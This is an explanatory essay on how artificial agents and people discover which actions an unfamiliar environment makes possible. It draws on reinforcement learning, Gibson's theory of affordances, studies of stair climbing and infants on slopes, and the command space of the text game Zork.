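# Discovering affordances in unfamiliar environments: how an agent finds out which actions are possible before it learns which to choose

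## When the list of possible actions is missing

An affordance is an action that an environment makes possible for an agent with a particular body and abilities. For example, a staircase affords climbing to most adults but not to a newborn. Discovering affordances in an unfamiliar environment means finding out what one can do there. People often do this, such as when they use a hotel shower, try a new phone, or play a video game without reading the manual. Artificial agents seldom have to, because in most research on programs that learn to act, the researcher gives the program a list of actions at the start, and the program learns which of them to choose.

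In *The Theory of Affordances*, the psychologist James Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill, relative to that animal's body. A person can use a stone that fits the hand as a missile, a hammer or a paperweight, but a fish can't use it in any of these ways.

### An agent that knows its buttons

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. One example is an agent learning to play Breakout, an Atari game in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The state is the situation at a given moment, including the positions of the paddle and ball, the ball's direction, and which bricks remain. An action is a joystick movement or a button press. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, here the change in score. A policy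 is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "if the ball is falling to the left of the paddle, go left".

The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, write it as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state will then be s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The probabilities depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected total of discounted rewards. Under the best policy, the value V* of a state satisfies

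V*(s) = max over a in A of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states. An agent that starts out ignorant of r and P can estimate them from experience. Without A it cannot begin, because it has nothing to take the maximum over.

For Atari games, A comes with the software. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) describes an interface that connects researchers' programs to the games. The interface provides 18 joystick actions and specifies the smallest set that each game needs. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network with one output per action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. The network estimated the future reward of each action from the screen's pixels, and the agent mostly took the action with the highest estimate. It beat all earlier methods on six of seven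 games and a human expert on three. Mnih and colleagues stress that the agent learned from only the picture, the score, the signal that a game had ended and the set of possible actions, "just as a human player would". This comparison is fair for a person with a joystick in hand, but less so for the first-time player whom Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) imagine in *MDPs with Unawareness*, who presses the arrow keys without knowing that the game also responds to eye movements in front of the webcam.

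### Three things an agent may not know

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* introduces the field with an invented dialogue between an agent and its environment. In the opening line, the environment tells the agent that it is in state 65 and has 4 possible actions. Without being told its possible actions, an agent might not know which inputs the environment accepts, what each one does, or what each is good for. It can know one of these without knowing the others.

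Someone who understands exactly how a Rubik's cube turns may still be unable to solve it, as the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* remarks. This person lacks only the knowledge of which turns are useful. Another textbook chapter, *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, gives an example with six states and four actions (upR, upC, left and right), in which the agent starts with the list of actions but doesn't know what they do or how to earn rewards. In *World Programs for Model-Based Learning and Planning* (2019), the agent doesn't know the action set, which actions are available in each state or what they do. Its only clue about the actions is a limited record of which states followed which. It does know the reward function, so it has a standard for judging actions before it knows what they are.

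Each question requires different evidence. An error message, or its absence, usually shows at once whether the environment accepted an input. To learn an effect, the agent has to compare the situation before and after, several times if the outcome varies. Usefulness can take far longer to learn. In Atari games, Mnih and colleagues note, feedback about an action may come many thousands of time-steps later. The agent also may not know when to stop looking for accepted inputs because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, after finding five actions it may have no way to tell whether there is a sixth.

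### What one can do with a rock

Fulda, Ricks and colleagues (2017) observe in *What can you do with a rock?* that one can throw or drop a rock but cannot traverse, enumerate or impeach it. One cannot unlock a rock either, but a player of a text adventure, a game in which one types commands and reads what happens, can still type "unlock rock". This command is a candidate action, which is anything the agent could try, whether or not the environment accepts it. A valid action is a candidate that the environment accepts and that changes its state in the present situation. Anyone with hands can physically drop a rock, but "drop rock" is valid only while the player is holding it. A valid action is not always useful. Dropping the rock may free a hand for something better, or it may leave the player with nothing to throw at a window.

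Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Fiction Games*, define a valid command in a text adventure as one that the game recognises and that changes the state of the game. *Modeling Worlds in Text* (2021) lists the eighteen valid commands at one moment of such a game, including the four compass directions and six ways of putting something down. Throwing the lantern and walking north are both valid, and the list doesn't show which brings the player closer to winning. The list would also be different in the next room. What a robot can do depends on its circumstances too. In an example from *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), a pick-up command lifts the block when the robot's hand is next to it, but when the hand is across the room, it closes on nothing.

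People who write action lists by hand tend to decide which actions are useful as well as which are possible. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects empty cans in an office. With a low battery it can search, wait or recharge. With a high battery its action set, meaning all the actions it can take in that situation, contains only searching and waiting, because recharging then "would always be foolish". The robot could still drive to its charger, but the designer has removed that option so that it doesn't have to learn to avoid it. Fulda and colleagues deliberately make a similar cut. They look for actions that "seem reasonable" rather than everything physically possible, so they exclude eating a pencil, though a person can do it. This saves a great deal of effort, but it would leave an agent unable to solve a game that required eating the pencil. Khetarpal and colleagues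 separate what is possible from what is useful, so a coffee machine affords making coffee even to an agent that should be going to bed.

### Proposing and choosing

An agent without a list of possible actions has to generate candidate actions and choose among them. It cannot choose an action that was never generated. In the equation above, an agent that knows only some of the actions in A takes its maximum over those, so the result can equal the true maximum but never exceed it. More practice improves the agent's estimates of rewards and probabilities but does not add the missing actions.

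In the six-state example, going left from one particular state earns a reward of 10, so the agent should do it as often as it can. Suppose the agent didn't know that "left" was a possible action. It would still collect the reward occasionally, because the risky upward action, upR, acts as "left" one time in ten. It could learn that the state sometimes yields a reward but would have no way to earn it deliberately.

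In *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) complain that laboratory studies of decisions nearly always supply the options, as buttons to press or objects to pick, whereas someone who has just missed a train has to come up with ways to spend the hour. They define an option as a mental representation of something one might do. An affordance exists whether or not anyone has it in mind. A person may therefore have an option without an affordance, such as a plan to see a painting tomorrow at a museum that, unknown to them, will be closed. A person may also overlook something feasible and so never do it.

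Proposing every possible action does not solve the problem. Fulda and colleagues point out that the action set must be large enough for any situation the agent may meet, but every addition makes the search longer. In *Generating options and choosing between them*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues simulated this trade-off with 1,000 possible actions. Working out how good an action would be in the present context took 1 unit of time, carrying one out took 25, and the agent had 1,025 units in total. An agent that evaluated all 1,000 actions found the best one but had time to perform it only once. An agent that relied on stored averages of how well each action had gone in the past could act 41 times, but its choices were worse. Whenever those averages were an imperfect guide to the present, the agents that earned the most reward used them to pick between 2 and 12 candidates and evaluated only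 those. According to *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (2024), listing every action is infeasible when there are very many, and some recent software agents make a similar compromise by keeping only the top few candidates at each step.

People seem to work in much the same way. Morris and colleagues ran nine experiments with 3,972 participants. In one, people imagined that they had just had dental surgery, could eat nothing moist, chewy or with seeds in it, and had to decide what to cook. They then listed every food that had crossed their minds. Of these foods, 66% scored above the midpoint for how much the person liked them in general, but only 49% did for how well they suited the evening's restrictions. Past liking mostly determined which foods came to mind, and present circumstances mattered mainly when people chose among them. One weakness of the method is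 that the lists depend on people's memory of their own thoughts. A larger limitation for unfamiliar environments is that everyone in the study already knew a great many foods. An agent that is new to a place has only stored averages from elsewhere, if it has any.

Hausknecht and colleagues roughly measured how much lower artificial agents score when they must propose their own actions. Across 32 text adventures, even an agent that received the valid actions at every step, and only had to choose among them, scored low, averaging 10.7% of the maximum. An agent that assembled its own commands from sentence patterns and a vocabulary averaged 6.1%, and one that picked at random from eleven stock commands averaged 1.8%. The gap between the first two scores doesn't isolate the effect of having the list, because the agents' networks also differed in design and the second agent had seen the valid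 actions as hints during training. Without those hints, it would presumably have done worse.

### Starting from bytes

*The Emergence of Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes YamRL, a program that receives no list of actions and no information about their type, their range or how many numbers they consist of. It generates one byte at a time, at first choosing among the 256 possible values with equal probability. A decoder, the same for every task, converts the bytes into a value, such as a whole number, a decimal number, a list or a piece of text. The environment then executes the value or rejects it. A rejection gives a reward of −0.1 and leaves the state unchanged. Training raises the probability of byte sequences that turned out better than expected.

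The program learned three tasks separately. In DoorKey, the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal, and the environment accepts whole-number commands. Gridworld accepts a list of two numbers and converts them into a move across a grid. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the environment accepts one decimal number as a force. Each training run took between about 560,000 and 2.6 million candidates. The environment accepted 70.6% of them in DoorKey, 57.9% in CartPole and about 1% in Gridworld. After training, the program succeeded in 36 of 60 test episodes in DoorKey, 29 of 60 in CartPole and 50 of 60 in Gridworld. Hou and colleagues explain that the agent did best in Gridworld, despite the low acceptance rate, because it could simply try again from the same square after a rejection. Few real environments allow retries without a penalty, and an acceptance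 rate of 1% would be a serious problem where a failed attempt breaks something or uses up a turn.

The records also show that an action the environment accepts may not be useful, or may have the same effect as another action. CartPole accepts any force up to a million newtons in either direction, but the forces in successful episodes all fell between about −32 and 31 newtons. In Gridworld, successful episodes contained 2,959 different pairs of numbers, although many pairs produce the same move.

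YamRL had some help from its reward and its decoder. In DoorKey and Gridworld, the reward included a bonus for progress, such as picking up the key, so Hou and colleagues gave hints about which actions were useful while withholding the list of possible ones. The decoder also reads 160 of the 256 single bytes as whole numbers between −80 and 79, so an untrained YamRL produces a small whole number in five attempts out of eight. This built-in bias makes some candidate actions more likely than others, as prior knowledge from earlier experience or training does in other agents. The study did not include an agent that had the action list, so it did not measure how much the missing list hindered YamRL.

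An obvious objection is that every agent has a fixed list of actions at some level: YamRL has the 256 bytes, a person has muscles, and a player has a keyboard. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that any series of changing action sets can be merged into one large set, with each situation making part of it available, much as human limbs have the same movements everywhere but the context determines which are possible. This is formally right but changes little in practice, because the merged set may be far too large to try. Halpern and colleagues distinguish the potential actions in a video game, which include every combination of mouse movements, key presses and glances at the webcam, from the typically small number that have an appreciable effect. A person can know every key on a keyboard without knowing the commands. They add that most humanoid robots have more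 than 20 degrees of freedom, and no designer can write down in advance the movements that will carry one over uneven rocks. The designer chooses the level at which to define actions. In an exercise from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a driver's actions could be muscle twitches, torques on the tyres or decisions about where to go. If the designer chooses muscle twitches, the list is certain but the search is enormous.

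### Where candidates come from

How long the search takes therefore depends heavily on the source of the candidates. A person can see, without trying, that a step is low enough to climb. YamRL uses blind trial, which requires almost no knowledge but a great many attempts. A human player who finds a locked chest thinks of a key because of years of experience with chests. An agent without that experience has, as Hausknecht and colleagues put it, no reason to prefer opening a chest to eating it, but it can get much of the missing knowledge from text written by people. A robot can push an object to see whether it rolls, then expect other objects of that shape to do the same. An agent that can write programs can combine several simple actions into a new one that nobody had listed, name it, and use it from then on as a single candidate.

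## Gibson's affordances and the studies of stairs and slopes

Whether a step is low enough to climb depends on both the step and the observer's legs. Gibson built his theory on relations of this kind. According to *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* (Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso, 2018), he introduced the word "affordance" in the 1960s as an alternative to what philosophers call value. *Rediscovering Affordance* (Liao, Todi and colleagues, 2021) quotes a later definition, which ties an affordance to a thing's material and surfaces, both considered in relation to a particular animal.

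In the 1979 chapter, Gibson uses the ground as an example. A surface supports an animal if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight. A physicist could measure all four properties, but how large or rigid the surface must be depends on the animal. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a person. A firm, flat surface at knee height is a seat, so a child's seat is lower than an adult's. A person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch cube.

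Gibson also separated affordances from needs. The psychologist Kurt Koffka had argued that a postbox invites posting only when one has a letter to send. Gibson argued that the postbox always affords posting, and having a letter merely makes people pay attention to it. If he was right, an agent can find out what a place affords before it has a task.

### Seeing what a thing is for

Most theories of perception in Gibson's day held that the eye delivers meaningless sensations, from which the mind infers size, distance and use. Gibson thought this inference was unnecessary, because the light reaching the eye already has a structure that depends on the surfaces it bounced off. Lobo and colleagues illustrate this with a room full of fog. Plenty of light enters the eye, but it is the same from every direction, so the person sees no surfaces. When the fog clears, the light varies by direction in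 ways that correspond to the walls, the floor and the furniture.

Graves, Günther and Luo (2020), in *Affordance as general value function*, describe what this information could be for a staircase. Someone at the bottom sees the vertical faces of the steps and, between them, strips of the treads. The steeper the stairs, the more of the view the vertical faces fill. An infant's eyes are so low that it sees almost no tread. The view from a person's own eye level already depends on their size, so in this example they don't have to estimate a height in centimetres and compare it with the length of their leg.

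Gibson admitted that perception can go wrong. People walk into closed glass doors because the light from a closed glass door is nearly the same as the light from an open doorway. He thought such cases were exceptions and that people usually perceive the basic affordances directly, "without an excessive amount of learning". He also thought that a perceiver does not need to classify a thing to know what to do with it.

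### Property or relation

Ecological psychologists, who continue Gibson's programme, still argue about what affordances are, as the blog post *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026) acknowledges. Michael Turvey held that they are dispositions of things in the environment, meaning tendencies that show themselves in the right circumstances, as a fragile glass breaks when struck. On this view, a step has the property of being climbable, which shows itself when an animal with the matching ability comes along. Anthony Chemero held that an affordance belongs to neither the animal nor the environment alone but is a relation between them, as "taller than" is a relation between two people.

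Chemero objected to treating affordances as dispositions because a disposition always shows itself in the right circumstances, whereas a person who can climb a step sometimes trips on it. He treats affordances as relations that involve a norm, a standard by which an attempt counts as success or failure. Lobo and colleagues doubt that this fits Gibson's claim that light specifies affordances by natural law. The choice between the two views changes little for an agent trying to find out what it can do, since either way it has to know something about its own abilities as well as about the step. The point about tripping matters more in practice, because it means that one failed attempt does not prove an action impossible.

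Donald Norman, who brought the word into design in the 1980s, used it more narrowly, for the actions that users perceive to be possible, and came to speak of "perceived affordance". A door that opens only when pushed on a blank panel affords opening in Gibson's sense, but it may have no perceived affordance for a visitor who sees nothing to push. William Gaver, another design researcher, used "hidden" for affordances that people cannot perceive and "false" for ones that they wrongly perceive. An agent in a new environment therefore has to correct two kinds of mistake, overlooking valid actions and trying actions that the environment will reject. Gibson's 1979 chapter says that an observer "may or may not perceive" an affordance that is there all along, which is hard to reconcile with Liao and colleagues' claim that his affordances are exclusively perceived ones.

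### How high a step can people climb?

William Warren turned Gibson's examples into measurements. Mace (1983) summarised Warren's experiments in *Proceedings of a Meeting of the International Society of Ecological Psychology*. Warren showed slides of stairs to short people, about 162.5 cm tall, and tall people, about 193 cm, and asked whether they could climb each staircase. The stairs were photographed beside a chair, and the same chair stood next to the screen to give the scale. Warren then found the critical height, the step height that people judged climbable half the time.

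Tall people accepted higher steps than short people, but the difference disappeared when Warren divided the critical height by leg length. Both groups accepted steps up to about 0.88 of their leg length, or 0.89 in the talk that Mace reported. That is a step of about 70 cm for an 80 cm leg and about 84 cm for a 95 cm leg.

Warren compared this with a limit he had calculated from the body:

critical height = leg length + upper leg − lower leg.

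The formula follows from the posture of someone about to step up. The standing leg is straight, so the hip is one leg length above the floor. The other foot is on the step with the knee bent as far as it will go, so the thigh folds back down along the shin. The hip is therefore at the height of the step, plus the lower leg, minus the upper leg. Setting the two hip heights equal gives the formula. If the upper leg makes up 44% of the whole leg, the formula gives 0.88 of leg length, which agrees with people's judgements.

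Warren also looked for the most comfortable step height. Low steps are easy, but a climber needs more of them to reach the same floor. He measured how much oxygen people used on a stair treadmill with adjustable steps, and found that climbing took the least energy when the step height was 0.257 of leg length for tall people and 0.261 for short people. When other observers rated pictures of stairs for comfort, or chose between pairs, they preferred steps of about 0.26 of leg length. So they could see which steps they could climb and also which would take the least energy.

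This is good evidence that adults judge stairs by a ratio to their own bodies, but weaker evidence about how they do it. The people in the study had climbed stairs for decades, so the experiment cannot separate direct perception from long experience. Not every later stair study has found the difference between tall and short observers. Franchak and Adolph (2014), in *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions*, add that comparing tall and short groups is a crude method, and that checking whether a person's judgement is right requires measuring what that person can do.

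Franchak and Adolph also object to the critical height itself. In their example, a narrow-shouldered woman and a broad-shouldered man walked through openings of different widths. The woman got through without turning her shoulders on half of her attempts when the opening was 46.6 cm wide, and the man when it was 55.2 cm. Both sometimes succeeded at slightly narrower openings and sometimes failed at slightly wider ones. Franchak and Adolph therefore describe an affordance as a curve that gives the probability of success at each width. An agent that tries an action twice can observe a success rate of only 0, 50 or 100%, so near the middle of the curve it needs many more attempts to estimate its chance of success. The curve can also move. For one woman they followed through pregnancy, the narrowest doorway she could squeeze through grew wider from week to week, then narrower after the birth.

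### Infants at the top of a slope

Infants show these changes on a larger scale, because within a few months they go from lying to crawling to walking. The best-known early experiment on what they perceive is the visual cliff, which Eleanor Gibson, a developmental psychologist and James Gibson's wife, designed with Richard Walk. It is a platform with a drop covered by strong glass. Many crawling infants patted the glass but would not go out on it, even when their mothers called from the other side. Lobo and colleagues report that infants avoided the drop as soon as they could crawl, which would fit the idea that perceiving such an affordance takes little learning. But younger infants were very hard to test, because they could not move towards the edge or away from it.

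The cliff had the same shallow and deep sides for every child, so an infant could avoid the deep side without knowing anything about the limits of its own ability. Karen Adolph and her colleagues therefore built a walkway with a slope adjustable from 0 to 50° in 2° steps, as *Decisions at the Brink* describes. A slope that was safe for one child could be risky for another, so they estimated the steepest slope each infant could get down and then tested that infant on slopes above and below that limit. An adult walked alongside to prevent falls. Infants who came back for repeated tests became more cautious, which suggests that they had not simply learned to rely on the adult.

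Franchak and Adolph combined the results of six such studies of walking down slopes, covering 178 infants aged 10 to 18 months. Age accounted for 41% of the differences in how steep a slope the infants could manage, and walking experience for 60%. Two children of the same age and similar size may therefore have quite different sets of valid actions. A designer who scaled everything to leg length, as Warren did for adults, would miss differences in balance and strength.

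Lobo and colleagues report that infants' judgements of slopes did not transfer from crawling to walking. If the infants had learned a fact about the slope, such as that 30° is too steep, or a general fear of steep places, they should have been careful when walking too. They seem to have learned how slopes relate to crawling, and had to learn the relation again for walking. *Infant Drowning Prevention*, a review that extends this research to water, states that infants gain control of their movements quickly, while their perception of where they can safely move lags behind.

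### Exploration as learning to perceive

Eleanor Gibson gave the fullest account within the ecological school of how such learning happens. She argued that the information is already in the light and that learners get better at picking it out, rather than adding knowledge to a poor stimulus. Lobo and colleagues divide this process into attunement, in which the learner comes to notice the pattern that specifies an affordance, and calibration, in which the learner adjusts behaviour to the values of that pattern. For stairs, attunement would mean noticing how much of the view the vertical faces fill, and calibration would mean learning how much they can fill before the steps are too high for one's own legs to climb.

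Both require movement. An infant who pats the glass, or leans over the edge of a slope and draws back, produces information it did not have a moment earlier. *Rediscovering Richard Held* contrasts Eleanor Gibson with her husband, James, who thought self-produced movement was helpful to perception but not necessary, while she gave exploration a much larger role. She also expected learners to start again whenever their bodies changed, as Adolph's infants did.

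A new ability also gives infants more to explore, since being able to carry an object lets them learn more about it. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* cites a study by Karasik and colleagues of 50 infants observed at 11 and 13 months. Those who walked were more likely than those who crawled to reach distant objects, carry them, and bring them to their mothers to share.

### Finding out by success and failure

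Liao and colleagues object that none of this explains how people discover affordances. Gibson wrote that observers pick up the information, and later theorists wrote that observers learn to pick it up, but Liao and colleagues argue that nobody specified the mechanism. Comparing a step with one's legs also doesn't explain what should happen after someone judges a staircase climbable, tries it and fails.

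Their answer is reinforcement learning. A person who sees a knob has learned from past successes and failures which hand movements are likely to work on similar-looking objects. When the knob resembles nothing familiar, the person imagines several movements and predicts how each would turn out. People also learn names for types of movement, such as "press" and "rotate", which lets them reason about actions and tell others about them. In this account an affordance is the learned expectation, so it changes when a movement fails. That is closer to Norman's usage than to Gibson's. For Gibson, a staircase that someone tried and failed to climb would have been unclimbable for that person from the start, and the failure would have changed only the person's opinion of it.

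They tested the idea on 24 adults with small 3D-printed controls. In the first study, participants used two sets, each with a round control and a rectangular one. In one set the round control turned and the rectangular one could be pressed, and in the other set it was the reverse. After using each set, participants looked at a new round object without touching it and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that one could press, rotate, pull, slide or tilt it. Their ratings for pressing depended on which set they had just used, but their ratings for rotating did not, perhaps because their lifelong experience with round dials outweighed a few minutes in the laboratory.

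Ratings for pulling and sliding fell between the two rounds, since none of the four controls had allowed either. One participant said of pulling, "I don't think of this action or try to simulate it anymore." Ruling out an action after four controls saves effort if the next control is like them, but would hide the right action if it isn't. The study provides less evidence about where candidate actions come from, because the experimenters supplied the list of five.

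In the second study, participants had to come up with the actions themselves. They saw a control that looked like a slider but moved only when pressed. In each round they named the most likely action without touching the control, then tried only that action. In the first round 22 of the 24 chose sliding, one chose rotating and one chose pulling, and none of these actions worked. Seven chose pressing in the second round, nine more in the third and seven more in the fourth. The remaining participant gave up after three rounds, convinced that the control did nothing.

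Four of the seven who found pressing in the second round still went on to a third. They could not know that pressing was the only action, which is the difficulty Halpern and colleagues raise about knowing when a search is complete.

Participants also rated how they had reached their decisions. After the first failure, they gave imagined movement a median of 7 out of 7, compared with 5 for recognising the object and 4 for comparing its size with their hands. Liao and colleagues take this as support for their theory, but people's reports about their own thinking are weak evidence for a mechanism. Participants also had little basis for recognising the object once they had learned that it was not a slider.

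### A simulated arm, and affordances as predictions

Liao and colleagues also built a simulated robot arm with seven motors. At each moment it applied seven forces, one for each joint. It received a reward of 1 for operating a control, and small penalties for moving fast and for keeping its fingers far from the handle. After training, it succeeded in 91.3% of trials with buttons and 94.5% with sliders. They then gave it the false slider. At first the arm mostly tried to slide it, but with further practice it changed to pressing, as people had. It needed nearly 40 updates of its policy to reach a 90% success rate, whereas people needed two to four attempts. The difference in attempts is probably larger than these figures suggest, since one update usually draws on many attempts.

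Liao and colleagues attribute the difference to three things people bring to the first attempt: long experience with everyday objects, the use of recognition and size as well as imagined movement, and a general ability to learn from few examples. The arm also had help that affects how far the study explains discovery. The designers specified its motors and the range of forces, told it through the reward when it had succeeded, and supplied the labels "press" and "slide". The arm discovered how to combine known motor commands into a movement that worked. This is real discovery, but it is narrower than what an agent must do when it doesn't know what counts as a command.

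Graves and colleagues use reinforcement learning in a different way, and try to keep Gibson's claim that perception is direct. They propose that to perceive an affordance is to predict the result of a particular course of action, using a general value function. This is like the value of a state in an MDP, except that it predicts the future total of any number the agent can measure under a given policy, such as a sensor reading, instead of future reward. Their example is a self-driving car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. A neural network could predict directly from the sensor data how the turn would end if the car began now, without first identifying each vehicle and simulating its path. Half a second later the gap may have closed, and the same turn would end in a collision.

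A programmer can implement this, and the car can learn the predictions from its own driving. But like Khetarpal and colleagues, who define affordances formally for an MDP, Graves and colleagues start from a known set of actions. Their method can learn how well a left turn would go only after someone has proposed turning left.

### What a machine designer can use

The studies of stairs and slopes give a designer good reason not to write one list of valid actions for every machine. A step that one robot can climb will stop another with shorter legs, and the same robot may fail on it when carrying a load. When size sets the limit, it helps to store that limit as a ratio, since a single ratio fit Warren's observers although they differed in height by 30 cm. The infant results suggest that a machine will have to practise actions that depend on balance or strength, and practise them again after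 any change to its body.

Perception can also reduce the number of candidates before the machine tries anything. A hand can make an enormous number of movements, yet people facing the false slider needed only about three attempts on average, even though its appearance misled nearly all of them at first.

Gibson did not supply a procedure for any of this. He held that complex patterns in the light specify affordances, but conceded that experimenters could not think of a way to measure them. He wrote of the brain only that it "resonates" to the information, a description that a programmer cannot implement. In nearly all of these experiments, someone had already chosen the action. Warren asked people whether they could climb, and Adolph's infants stood at the top of a slope with one obvious way to go. An agent can use the ratio of 0.88 to judge which steps it can climb only if it is already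 considering climbing.

Gibson's theory is even less useful where there are no surfaces to see. Norman complained that graphic designers claim to have added an affordance when they have only drawn something on a screen that suggests an action. He wrote that such a drawing is symbolic communication and works only if the user knows the convention. Commands typed into a text game are also symbolic, and work only if the player knows the convention.

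## Counting the possible commands in the text game Zork

Zork, a text adventure from the early 1980s, begins in an open field west of a white house, beside a small mailbox. The game describes the scene but doesn't list the possible commands. Microsoft's *Jericho Quick-start*, the guide to a research tool for such games, lists four commands that have an effect here: "north", "south", "west" and "open mailbox". Most people would soon try all four, because they know about compass directions and mailboxes. A program without this knowledge might have only the 697 words that the game recognises, and no reason to try one combination before another.

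In 1963, the computer scientist John McCarthy described a similar difficulty using the example of a monkey in a room with a chair, a stick and some bananas hanging from a hook. In *The Text-Based Adventure AI Competition*, Atkinson, Baier and colleagues (2018) recall that McCarthy distinguished between whether some series of actions would get the bananas and whether the monkey could efficiently work out that those actions exist. They argue that research on game-playing programs tends to avoid the second problem by fixing the available actions in advance.

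### From 240 billion word strings to about a hundred actions

Hausknecht and colleagues start with a program that writes four-word commands from a vocabulary of 700 words. Each of the four positions can hold any of the 700 words, so the number of candidates is

700 × 700 × 700 × 700 = 700⁴ ≈ 240 billion.

Nearly all of the possible commands are nonsense, such as "lantern the north open". Hausknecht and colleagues suggest that a game might be able to interpret 100 million of them, and that perhaps a hundred would change anything at a given moment.

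A program can avoid most of the nonsense by using action templates, which are command patterns with blanks, such as "put _ in _". Each template corresponds to a subroutine in the game, so researchers can obtain the full set by decompiling the game, which means turning the finished program back into something readable. A typical game has about 200 templates with up to two blanks each. With 700 words for each blank, this gives

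200 × 700² = 98 million candidates,

or about 2,450 times fewer than before. Templates put the words in a sensible order but do not make the commands sensible, so "put north in mailbox" remains a candidate. Zork has 237 templates and 697 words, which gives 237 × 697² ≈ 115 million candidates. The same calculation gives about 7 million for *9:05*, a short game about oversleeping, and almost 2.3 billion for *Trinity*.

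These figures are upper limits, because a template with one blank can be filled in only 700 ways, not 490,000. If half of the 200 templates had one blank, the total would be about 49 million.

A hundred valid actions is a high estimate. In the 2020 version of their paper, Hausknecht and colleagues put the number at ten. *Modeling Worlds in Text* counted the valid actions at thousands of points in 36 games and found an average of 13 in Zork. The average was 45 in *Enchanter*, where the player can cast many spells, and between 2 and 30 in the other games. Finding a valid action by guessing takes longer when there are fewer of them.

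### How long guessing takes

Suppose 100 of the 98 million candidate commands are valid, and a program picks among the candidates uniformly at random. Each guess has a 1 in 980,000 chance of being valid, so the program needs 980,000 guesses on average to find a valid command. At one guess per second, that would take about 11 days.

Finding all 100 takes much more than 100 times as long as finding a few, because each discovery leaves fewer to find. The first takes 98 million / 100 guesses on average, the next takes 98 million / 99, and the last takes the full 98 million. The total is

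98 million × (1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 98 million × 5.19 ≈ 508 million guesses,

or about 16 years at one command per second. The first 50 actions account for only 67 million of these guesses. A program that keeps a record of what it has tried and never repeats itself needs at most 98 million guesses to find everything. The record hardly helps at the start, though, since the first valid action still takes about 970,000 guesses.

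In an Atari game with 18 joystick actions, an agent can try every action in 18 steps. If it chose at random, it would need about 63 steps on average to try them all. Atkinson and colleagues add that random text is far less likely to have any effect than random button presses in a shooting game.

The calculation for text games treats all candidate commands as equally likely. If a program instead picked a template first and then filled only the blanks in it, it would type "open mailbox" about once in 237 × 697 ≈ 165,000 guesses, rather than once in 115 million. Favouring short commands suits these games. For *NAIL*, Hausknecht, Loynd and colleagues (2019) collected 20,263 commands from walkthroughs (written solutions) for 188 text adventures. Over 90% of the commands were one or two words long, and 100 verbs accounted for 95% of these short commands. A program that knew these 100 verbs could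 pair each with every word in Zork's vocabulary in 69,700 attempts. It would still fail at any puzzle that required a rarer verb or a longer command.

### The search starts again after each command

The valid actions change as the game goes on. Hausknecht and colleagues print a record of one agent playing Zork, with the full list of valid actions at each step. After the agent opens the mailbox, "open mailbox" disappears from the list, and "close mailbox" and "take leaflet" appear. The list has 12 entries in the kitchen and 19 in a dark cellar. One of the cellar actions is "throw lantern at grue"; a grue is a monster that is likely to eat the player in the dark. Once the agent turns on the lantern, the list shrinks to seven.

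The walkthrough for Zork has 400 steps. At 980,000 guesses per step, an agent that searched from scratch each time would need 392 million guesses to find one valid action at every step, and most of those actions would not be the ones that solve the game. Memory reduces the number of guesses, since "north" works in many places and is worth trying first. It does not help the agent find a command it has never used, such as "push rug", which uncovers a trapdoor in the living room.

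The number of possible plans also multiplies with each added step. In the record, the agent earns its first 10 points by opening the mailbox, taking the leaflet, going south, going east, opening a window and going west through it into the kitchen. The lists of valid actions at these six steps had 4, 5, 6, 4, 5 and 6 entries. An agent choosing at random from the lists would follow exactly this route once in 4 × 5 × 6 × 4 × 5 × 6 = 14,400 attempts. An agent choosing at random from all 115 million candidates would do so about once in 2 × 10⁴⁸. The player can earn the same points without opening the mailbox or taking the leaflet, but searching all the candidates for the remaining four steps would still be impossible.

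An agent that has the lists of valid actions faces fewer choices at each step in Zork than it would with an Atari joystick. With an average of 13 valid actions, there are about 140 billion possible sequences of ten commands, compared with 3.6 trillion sequences of ten joystick actions. Without the lists, there are about 4 × 10⁸⁰ sequences, most of which include commands that do nothing. Zork is also hard because of, among other things, its mazes and the long delay before some actions prove useful.

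### How Jericho finds the valid actions

Jericho, which Hausknecht and colleagues described in 2019, is free software that connects learning programs to text adventures. For 56 of these games, it can also work out which actions are valid at a given moment. The procedure has six steps:

1. Identify the objects within reach, either by picking out the nouns in the game's description or by reading the object tree, the game's internal record of where everything is.
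2. Save the game.
3. Take a template and fill its blanks with objects, for example "put leaflet in mailbox".
4. Execute the command.
5. Compare the object tree with its earlier state. If it has changed, add the command to the list of valid actions.
6. Restore the saved game and try the next combination, until none remain.

In the object tree, the objects in a room branch off from the room, and the player's possessions branch off from the player. When the player takes the leaflet out of the mailbox, the leaflet moves from the mailbox's branch to the player's branch. Jericho detects this move without interpreting the text the game prints.

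The first step eliminates most of the candidate commands. If ten objects are within reach, a template with two blanks has 10 × 10 possible fillings instead of 697 × 697. Zork's 237 templates then produce at most 23,700 commands instead of 115 million. That is still a lot of commands to execute before every move. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tested how morally agents behave in 25 text adventures and left out agents that need the list of valid commands, because computing it takes so long. *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (Gontier, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reports that computing the list makes the games much slower to run.

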